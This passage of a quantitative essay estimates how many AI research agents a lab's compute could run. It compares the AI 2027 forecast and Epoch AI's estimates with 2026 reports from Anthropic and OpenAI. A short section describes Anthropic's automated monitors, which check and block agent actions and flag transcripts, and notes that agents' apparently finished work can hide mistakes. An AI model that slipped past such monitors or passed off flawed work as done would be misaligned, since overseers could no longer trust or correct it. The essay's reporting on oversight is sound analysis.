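Real systems also fall well short of their advertised bandwidth. In Epoch AI's fit, they reach 30% of it and have a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Under those assumptions, each of the 300,000 copies would write about 50 tokens per second instead of 230. If each copy also had 142,000 tokens of text in its cache, the median input in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, the speed would fall to about 14 tokens per second. A chip designed only for inference might do better than Nvidia's, and longer texts would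 give a lab more reason to compress the cache. Still, the speeds in the forecast are close to a theoretical maximum, while the memory could hold several times as many copies as Dean assumed.

The figures for the end of 2027 are too conservative in one respect. A model with a fifth of the parameters would normally have fewer and narrower layers, and so a smaller cache. If the number of layers and their width shrank by the same factor, the cache would fall to about a third of its size. The fourth-quarter chips could then run about 1.5 million copies at 430 tokens per second, using 65% of their peak arithmetic throughput.

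### A million copies or 600,000

Dean gives a larger figure in his summary than in his table. He writes that by the end of 2027 the company could deploy about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, still with 6% of its compute. He equates that speed with 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, per second. Together, the copies would write about 670 million tokens per second, 2.6 times as many as the table's 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each.

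Timing may explain part of the difference. The table gives averages for the quarter, during which the scenario's agents make their own software far more efficient. The hardware would also allow the higher figure if the cache shrank with the model. Bandwidth would then let each replica serve 1,000 copies at about 750 tokens per second, though the hardware would have to do arithmetic at two thirds of its peak rate.

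In the summary, Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words, or 13 tokens, per second. Steinhardt's figure was about 8 tokens per second. By Dean's figure, the speeds in the quarterly table are 17 to 32 times human speed.

Accounting for the copies' speed brings the forecast much closer to the largest published figures. At 60 million tokens per worker-year, the measure used for the other forecasts, the 300,000 copies of early 2027 amount to 36 million human-equivalents, and the 600,000 of late 2027 to 136 million. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents came to 73 million on the same scale. If a year's work takes 2 billion tokens instead, the AI 2027 copies amount to between 1.1 million and 4.1 million human-equivalents.

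### The forecast against the record

Dean's compute forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. He forecast averages of 250,000 H100e for 2024 and 1 million for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If its compute grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, OpenAI averaged 214,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025.

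The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. It converts OpenAI's electric power into chips using Nvidia's sales of each type. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending, gives nearly the same result for 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024, 506,000 H100e. Dean's figure for that date, 460,000, lies between the two methods' estimates.

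His forecast of the world total, 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, was also close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then and that, assuming chips take three months to install, roughly 16 million were running.

Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026, reaching 7 million H100e at the end of the year. The average for the year would be 3.8 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 4 million. OpenAI's internal plans for 2027 call for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. If each gigawatt continues to provide about a third more compute every year, 12 gigawatts would provide about 20 million H100e at the end of 2027. Dean expected 15 to 20 million, running on 10 gigawatts.

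OpenAI paid more for its compute than Dean expected the leading company to pay. He forecast that the leading company would spend $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Its 2025 spending works out at about $18,000 per H100e, compared with the forecast $12,500. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Higher prices make every use of compute more expensive, including running research agents, but so far they haven't kept OpenAI from getting the amount of compute in the forecast.

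AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, reached a similar conclusion in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to finish in February 2026. If training runs stay smaller than he forecast, the models are likely to be smaller too, and the same chips can run more copies of them. By his square-root rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters.

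The in-house chip is the least supported input. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, in data centres it rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Dean expected the new chip to depend on AI systems that could automate chip design, so a delay in AI progress would delay the chip too.

If the company used Nvidia's B200 instead of its in-house chip, the 400,000 H100e of early 2027 would be 160,000 B200s, with 44% of the bandwidth of the 4,000 in-house chips. They would have more than enough memory for 1,000 replicas and 300,000 copies. Each copy would write at most 100 tokens per second, and only about 27 with the bandwidth and delay from Epoch AI's fit. The lower speed is twice human speed as Dean measures it. The company could therefore run 300,000 copies without the in-house chip, but not at 230 tokens per second.

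He also considered Cerebras chips, which are each made from a whole silicon wafer. Each chip reads 21,000 terabytes per second, almost 30 times as much as the in-house chip, but holds only 44 gigabytes. A company would need 114 of them to hold one 5-terabyte set of weights, at $2 million to $3 million per chip. They could suit a few very fast copies but would hardly suit hundreds of thousands.

### How the later models treat the agents' compute

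The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier method for forecasting when AI would automate research. The main milestone in *AI 2027* was the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company whose programmers all match its best one, work 30 times as fast, and each have 30 copies. The new milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and its definition doesn't specify a number of copies or a speed.

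The model divides a company's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders. For each coding task, it then adds up the work of people and machines:

coding labour on a task = human labour + efficiency × compute assigned to the task

The efficiency is zero until the AI can do the task, and then grows as a power of the AI's general capability. This one number replaces the quantities Dean worked out from hardware: the size of the weights and caches, the batch size, the speed and the amount of text a task requires. A more capable model gets more work out of each H100e, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether that comes from more copies, faster copies or fewer tokens.

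The model calculates total coding labour with a formula in which abundant work on one task compensates poorly for scarce work on another. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them. Human programmers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and with the model's default setting total coding labour rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−3/2), which is 32 if f is 90%. More copies can't raise it past this limit until the AI learns to do more of the tasks. The model also applies a parallelism penalty, which reduces the 32-fold increase to less than sixfold.

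The need for experiments further limits the agents' value, because the company can't test all their ideas. The earlier timelines model treated labour as the only input. Adding experiment compute made the median forecast for the superhuman coder about a year later, according to AI Futures Project. Lower projections for the growth of the leading company's compute and staff accounted for roughly another year.

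The fixed proportions make the model less useful for estimating how many copies a company would choose to run. A company that divided its compute well would move chips between agents and experiments until one more H100e was equally useful in either place. The model doesn't impose this condition, partly because the best division is hard to define. For example, a company that cared only about having the best model at the end of the year would put all its compute into experiments first and then switch all of it to training. The share for agents is therefore an assumption, as it was for Dean.

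METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, simplified the role of the agents further in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and no task can substitute for another. If L is the amount of human labour and f is the fraction of tasks automated, each remaining task gets L ÷ (1 − f) of human labour. At 90% automation, that is ten times as much as with no automation. The AI labour on each automated task depends on compute and software efficiency, but it drops out of the equation for progress because people work more slowly and limit the pace of progress, so doubling the number of agents has no effect.

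That assumption makes sense only while people still do part of the work. As f approaches 100%, the human labour on each remaining task grows without limit, and at 100% the formula has no meaning. Once a company has automated everything, as in the second half of Dean's forecast, it can't be waiting for its human researchers, so the speed and number of its agents matter again.

In 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, estimates that AI makes programmers twice as productive and that the gain above their normal output doubles every five months. He equates the Automated Coder with a 20-fold speed-up, which would take about 21 months to reach at that rate. The median in the full model is 32-fold. The group thinks this is somewhat too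 high, because the model doesn't account for the fact that AI can do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do.

The update kept the model's December 2025 compute projections, although one of its authors, Brendan Halstead, now expects more spending on chips. Other changes shortened the forecasts. AI Futures Project reported that earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

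Even mid-2028 is more than a year after the superhuman coder arrives in *AI 2027*. Compute has grown almost on schedule, so a later date would give the company more chips when it automates its coding. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean forecast, the leading company would have about 32 million H100e by mid-2028. Six per cent of that is 1.9 million H100e, almost five times the compute he assigned to the agents in early 2027. It would be enough to run 1.4 million copies of the same model at the same speed. Even if the company added no chips after the end of 2027, it could run more than twice as many copies as he forecast for early 2027.

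## Epoch AI's count of digital workers

Dean forecast the hardware of a future company. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which Epoch AI published in October 2025, instead estimated how many people's work OpenAI's existing hardware could do. Its estimate was about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A digital worker is the same as a human-equivalent.

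Epoch AI was interested in economic growth. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of chips. OpenAI's yearly spending on compute roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from $6 billion to $13 billion, whereas no country can double its working population in a year.

### How many tokens OpenAI could produce

Epoch AI used reports in The Information, a technology news site, to estimate OpenAI's total compute at 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of it, or 480,000 H100e, ran models, and the rest went to training and experiments. Epoch AI's later estimates imply a similar total, about 1.2 million H100e in early October 2025.

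Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e can do around 10^25 FLOP of useful work a day. It assumes that newer chips calculate with 4-bit numbers and older ones with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so if all the chips used 8-bit numbers, their peak would be 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI's estimate is about 12% of that peak, near the middle of the assumed utilisation range of 5% to 30%.

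The next step is the compute per token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP:

tokens per day = 10^25 ÷ (1 to 6 × 10^11) = 17 trillion to 100 trillion

Epoch AI rounded this to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day and checked it against ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggested around 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for developers who pay to use the models in their own software, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two approaches had a median of 19 trillion.

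The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on assuming 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, and few chat replies are that long, although hidden reasoning adds tokens. In its 2026 work on inference capacity, Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where the average request produces about 800 tokens of output. At 800 tokens per message, ChatGPT and the developers together would account for only 4 trillion tokens a day.

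Epoch AI also compared its median with the roughly 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed in July 2025. That count very likely includes tokens the models read as well as tokens they wrote. If they read eight tokens for every one they wrote, the ratio Epoch AI later assumed for Google, they wrote about 4 trillion a day. OpenAI's chips may well have been able to write 19 trillion tokens a day, but its customers were probably not using that many.

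### How many tokens a workday takes

People think far more words than they speak or write, so Epoch AI based its first conversion on the speed of thought. Like Steinhardt, it arrived at 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers.

The count assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought, which can be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On harder work, it may need many more.

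The second conversion is based on the tokens a model actually uses. METR has timed people on software tasks and tested AI models on the same tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

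Epoch AI combined the two methods into its median of 7 million, which implies 2.7 million tokens per workday. The METR conversion alone would give almost the same median, since the geometric mean of its range's endpoints is 7.6 million workers. The much higher estimate from thinking speed helps explain why the interval extends to 300 million.

Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight probably understates the tokens for a full day's work. An agent on a day-long project has more text to keep track of and more of its own mistakes to find. Failed attempts also use tokens, so if an agent succeeds half the time, each finished task takes on average twice as many tokens as a single attempt.

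The count of digital workers also depends on whether we include the tokens an agent reads. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed cites token counts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR gave to both agents and human experts. In an eight-hour run, the agents used an average of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would cover 38 million such runs if we count only output, but 640,000 if we count input as well.

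Both counts are wrong because most of the input is old text that a lab can cache. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites OpenRouter data in which cached prompts make up more than 85% of agents' tokens. It also describes a consultancy where rereading old conversation made up 96% of coding agents' input. At that rate, a RE-Bench run would have 1.2 million new input tokens and half a million output tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would cover about 11 million runs. That is close to Epoch AI's median, although an agent running for eight hours doesn't necessarily do as much work as an expert would in eight hours.

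Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding took 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. OpenAI's traffic in 2025 was largely chat, so the number of messages it handled is a poor guide to how many agents it could have run.

### Which assumption moves the answer most

The table gives Epoch AI's range for each input and how much the number of workers changes across that range.

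| Input | Range | Change in the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e | 1.75-fold |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6-fold |
| Compute per token | 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP | 6-fold |
| Tokens per workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |

The count of digital workers depends far more on tokens per workday than on any other input. Even if OpenAI published its exact number of chips and the size of GPT-5, the count would still range from a few million to tens of millions.

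The extremes of these ranges give a maximum of 420 million workers (100 trillion tokens at 240,000 per worker) and a minimum of 1.25 million (10 trillion tokens at 8 million per worker). The published interval starts lower, at 400,000, so Epoch AI must have allowed for values outside these ranges.

### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

Instead of counting tokens, some earlier forecasters divided the available compute by an estimate of how much a human brain uses. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is enough for about 100,000 brains.

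Epoch AI describes the figure of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times as large. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. Denain and colleagues also mention "tens of millions of digital workers" in their subtitle, so the ratio and the subtitle may both come from a draft with a higher estimate.

A factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the 100,000 brains run day and night, whereas each of Epoch AI's workers works eight hours a day. If the brain method also assumes eight-hour days, it gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's 7 million. With Karnofsky's lower estimate of the brain's computation, 10^14 FLOP per second, it gives 3.5 million, half of Epoch AI's figure.

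The remaining gap exists because GPT-5 uses much less computation than the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. To write at the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, GPT-5 needs between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less. The brain estimate might suit an AI that could do everything a person can, if such an AI needed as much computation as a brain, but it is a poor guide to the tasks GPT-5 already does with far less. Epoch AI adds that nobody knows precisely how much computation a brain performs.

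### What the 7 million leaves out

OpenAI's inference chips were already serving ChatGPT and paying developers, and Epoch AI used that traffic to check its token count. OpenAI would have had to turn those customers away to put 7 million digital workers on its own projects. If it had also stopped training and experiments and switched those chips to inference, the total would have risen to about 16 million workers, but the company would have had no way to improve its models.

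The count covers only tasks that AI can do, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as 7 million jobs. Most jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of compute. GPT-5 was cheap for the tasks it could do. An hour of debugging that might cost $50 to $100 from an engineer would cost $1 to $10 in tokens. Epoch AI expects the count to become a lower bound on AI's economic effect as AI learns more tasks. It also notes that the world's workforce is about a hundred times larger than the count. The leading AI labs together employ only about 10,000 people, so a few million digital workers would matter far more in AI research than in the economy as a whole.

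The count also leaves out speed. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to 220 million per second, enough for 4.4 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. At that speed, a copy needs 15 hours to write the 2.7 million tokens of an average workday. OpenAI would get 7 million workdays of work done every day, but a job that takes a person an eight-hour day would take a copy nearly twice as long, unless several copies could share it.

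Epoch AI accounted for memory only through its utilisation figure. It acknowledged that a better method would model memory bandwidth directly, as Dean did. The 10^25 FLOP a day is 24% of the chips' 16-bit peak. At the 4.5% utilisation that Epoch AI's later model implies for 25,000-token inputs, OpenAI could have run 1.3 million digital workers instead of 7 million.

### Two lower estimates

*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, uses prices to estimate how much human work AI chips could do. In METR's tests, $80 of AI usage did about as much as 13 hours of human work, or about $6 per hour of work. That is roughly half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour, so an hour of expert labour takes about half an H100-hour. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do 8 million hours of work every hour. The post concludes that even an AI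 able to do all knowledge work could replace only about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers.

This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because eight million agents running around the clock work as many hours as 24 million people on eight-hour days. At the same number of workers per H100e, OpenAI's 480,000 inference H100e would equal about 2.9 million digital workers, a little over 40% of Epoch AI's estimate.

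The conversion from dollars to chips is generous, though. It implies about $12 for an H100-hour, while OpenAI's spending in 2025 works out at about $2. At $2, the $6 would buy three H100-hours. However, Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges customers is gross profit, which leaves $3 for computation. An hour of expert labour then takes 1.5 H100-hours, and OpenAI's count falls to just under 1 million. All these results lie within Epoch AI's interval.

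Another blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates that the world's compute could support 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026. It assumes that 3.6 million H200s run models and that each server of eight can sustain 1,500 tokens per second with half its capacity set aside for busy periods, which is enough for 15 agents at 100 tokens per second each.

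An eight-hour day at that speed takes 2.9 million tokens, almost the same as the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median. The post's total is lower mostly because it assumes slower servers. Even before the reserve, it assumes 3,000 tokens per second, about a seventh of what LMSYS measured on eight H100s running DeepSeek's model with short inputs. It also assumes that each agent works 40 hours a week. If agents worked in shifts, the same servers could support about 28 million of them.

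### Supply and demand for tokens since 2025

OpenAI's capacity has grown quickly since the original count. If it reaches the 7 million H100e that Epoch AI expects for the end of 2026 and nothing else in the calculation changes, the count would rise from 7 million digital workers to about 45 million. Larger models or longer tasks would reduce that number.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI compute. At 2.7 million tokens per person per workday, these chips could do the work of 16 million to 640 million people, depending on the length of the input. Whether a lab can use such capacity for its own agents depends partly on customer demand.

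Epoch AI based its demand estimates on heavy users. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all the daily users generated as many tokens with AI as Meta's average employee, they would need 14 trillion output tokens a day, or roughly 200 million per second. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. If every daily user spent that much on Kimi K2.6, demand would reach 350 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 4 billion per second.

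Proxies for demand have been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. For medium-length inputs, demand is estimated at 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 6 billion, so demand would overtake supply in less than five months. For short inputs, demand is estimated at 200 million and supply at 20 billion, so it would take more than four years. For the longest inputs, the high estimate of demand is already eight times what the chips can supply.

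These comparisons are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce today's tokens are. Better software could also let small models replace large ones. Still, Epoch AI thinks a shortage of capacity is likely soon, especially for agents that process long texts, and expects it to raise the price of large models. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. In a shortage, every research agent a lab runs uses capacity that the lab could have sold to customers at a higher price.

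Supply may be growing faster than that article assumed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of cached text and about 1,000 new tokens, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, however, GB300s reached only about half the modelled output. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, a smaller gain, so growth may slow.

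Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 million to 171 million copies of today's best models at once. Working nonstop, the copies would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run.

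This method doesn't need an estimate of tokens per workday, the weakest part of the 2025 count, but it measures hours instead of work done. An hour in which an agent writes code ten times as fast as a person counts the same as an hour in which it makes no progress. The total also covers all companies' chips, whatever they are used for. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

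Li and Bye express more doubt than the May article about whether customers will want all this capacity. If 20% of the compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices will probably fall, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. But if demand did fall short, labs could use the idle chips to run far more research agents without giving up any sales.

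## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported about their own research agents in 2026

Dean and Epoch AI estimated how many agents a company's chips could run. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the agents their staff were already running. Anthropic counted agents and their actions, while OpenAI reported how long its agents ran and what their tokens would have cost a customer. Comparing the two companies with each other, or with Dean and Epoch AI's estimates, requires converting these figures to common units.

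### Anthropic's count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, as Amodei has urged them to.

The count of 30,000 agents in August covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company may have had more. It includes agents doing engineering as well as research. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent takes it. According to Mint, Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000.

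These figures give a rough idea of how busy the agents were:

seconds per decision = 30,000 agents × 2.68 million seconds in August ÷ 1 billion decisions = 80

A model can write much faster than that. The average request on OpenRouter produces about 800 tokens, which takes 16 seconds at 50 tokens per second. If Anthropic's agents write about that much per decision, each spends a fifth of its time writing and the rest reading, waiting for programs to finish or waiting for a person. About 6,000 of the 30,000 agents would then be writing at any given moment.

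On the same assumption, the agents together write about 300,000 tokens per second. That is the output of about 160,000 people if a worker-year is 60 million tokens, or fewer than 5,000 if it is 2 billion. Dean forecast that 300,000 copies would write 69 million tokens per second in early 2027. Anthropic had a tenth as many agents in August, but they may have written less than a hundredth as much text. Even if every agent wrote nonstop at 50 tokens per second, they would produce only 1.5 million tokens per second, about 2% of Dean's figure.

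The calculation is valid only if the 30,000 agents made all of the billion decisions. If agents on other platforms made some of them, those on the main platform acted less often than once every 80 seconds.

Most of the agents probably run only briefly. A second monitor reviews their work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, the average transcript would cover three to six minutes of one agent's time. A long project would then consist of many short sessions, with agents handing parts of the work to subagents.

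### The work Claude leads, and the compute for safety

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3.

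The 26% is a share of the work, not of the agents or the compute. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The index might rise because Claude has become more capable, or because staff now describe and divide their work in ways that suit Claude.

Anthropic also reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. It calls both estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

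Both percentages are shares of Anthropic's research compute that went to safety work, not the share used to run its agents. They are easy to misread, partly because Dean forecast that research agents would use 6% of a company's compute. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary described them as the share of the company's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work, and did not mention that the total was research compute.

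If AI-driven research is counted as part of all research compute, the two numbers imply that it used at most about half of the total. Safety work took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, and that amount can't exceed the 6% of all research compute that went to safety. This loose limit probably covers experiments as well as the agents that run them, so it doesn't show how much compute the agents alone used.

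### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

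By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents still worked fewer hours than the people, so the ratio more than tripled in about two months.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them come to 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher on a working day. Over a whole week, a researcher who works 40 hours would have 124 agent-hours spread over 168 hours, or a lower average of 0.74 agents running at any given moment.

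*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ratio measures time, not results. An agent that works for eight hours on a bug and fails to fix it still counts as a full workday.

If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and averaged 0.74 agents per researcher, about 1,500 agents would be running at any moment, a twentieth of Anthropic's 30,000. OpenAI would need about 40,000 researchers to match Anthropic's count at that ratio, four times as many people as Epoch AI thinks all the leading AI labs employ in total.

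Anthropic may well use agents more heavily than OpenAI, but the twentyfold gap between their figures is not a reliable measure of the difference. Anthropic's figure includes engineering, and it may count every subagent and every agent that is waiting for something. OpenAI's ratio covers only its research organisation, and one session with ten subagents might add either one or eleven hours of running time per hour, depending on how the company logs it.

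### What the agents cost per researcher

OpenAI also valued the tokens its researchers used at the rates it charges customers. In mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

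These amounts were soon out of date. A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* but subtitled "The jagged frontier", put the October median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the September figures.

The table converts dollars to tokens at $60 per million output tokens, including the cost of the input they require. Apple's reported allowance for its engineers implies this price for Claude Opus 4.7. The table then converts tokens to workdays at 2.7 million tokens per workday, the figure implied by Epoch AI's median.

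| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Output tokens, median researcher | 10 million | 25 million | 40 million |
| Human-equivalents, median researcher | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Human-equivalents, 90th percentile | 43 | 68 | 142 |

The last three rows could be several times too high or too low. OpenAI's models differ in price, and input costs less when agents reuse their caches. At the price of Kimi K2.6, the same money would buy five times as many tokens. The growth is also uncertain, because researchers who switch to a more expensive model spend more without using more tokens.

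A few researchers use far more than the rest, so multiplying the median by the number of researchers understates total use. In October, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400. Even if the lower half used nothing, the average was at least $3,260 a day, of which the top tenth accounted for at least $2,300. A company's demand for agents may therefore depend less on how many researchers it has than on how many of them learn to direct dozens of agents at once. OpenAI reports that a growing share of its researchers run four or more agents at a time.

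The same reasoning gives average spending of at least $940 a day in August. If the spending and the running time cover the same people, dividing $940 by 24.8 hours gives about $38 for each agent-hour. One copy writing 50 tokens per second would cost about $11 an hour at $60 per million tokens, so an "agent" in OpenAI's figures seems to use more than one ordinary stream of text. It might have subagents, run at a higher speed or read a lot of input. This is another reason to be careful when comparing OpenAI's agent-workdays with Anthropic's count.

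These are also customer prices. OpenAI's own cost is lower, so any estimate of how much of its compute the agents take has to account for the difference.

OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In answer to a separate question about staff, they said 40% of their team's headcount. These questions were hypothetical, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately, but the answers suggest that researchers would accept running fewer experiments to keep their agents.

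### How often the agents finish a task

Running time and spending include failures as well as successes. In September, OpenAI reported that people had to step in more than half the time on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. The November update gives estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
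| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If a lab retried the longer tasks and each attempt had the same chance of success, it would have needed 7.7 attempts per finished task in March and 2.9 in October. The same number of agents working at the same speed would then have finished 2.7 times as many tasks in October. In practice, an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so a researcher helps it instead. The number of tasks agents can finish then depends partly on how much time researchers have to help.

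The agents' success varied with the kind of work. They could monitor a training run on their own 79% of the time but launch one only 35% of the time, and they succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference systems. TechRadar reports that between August and October the success rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Mistakes in launching training runs can waste more compute than mistakes in monitoring them. An agent that misses a problem in a chart wastes some tokens and perhaps some hours of a run, while one that launches a badly designed run can waste hundreds of chips for a day. TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

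The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI nevertheless reached a record in August, and each contributor now ships several times as much code as before 2025. OpenAI warns that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. It also notes that the supply of compute grew at the same time as the use of its Codex coding agent, so the extra experiments can't be attributed to the agents alone.

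### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Everything so far comes from the companies. The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains.

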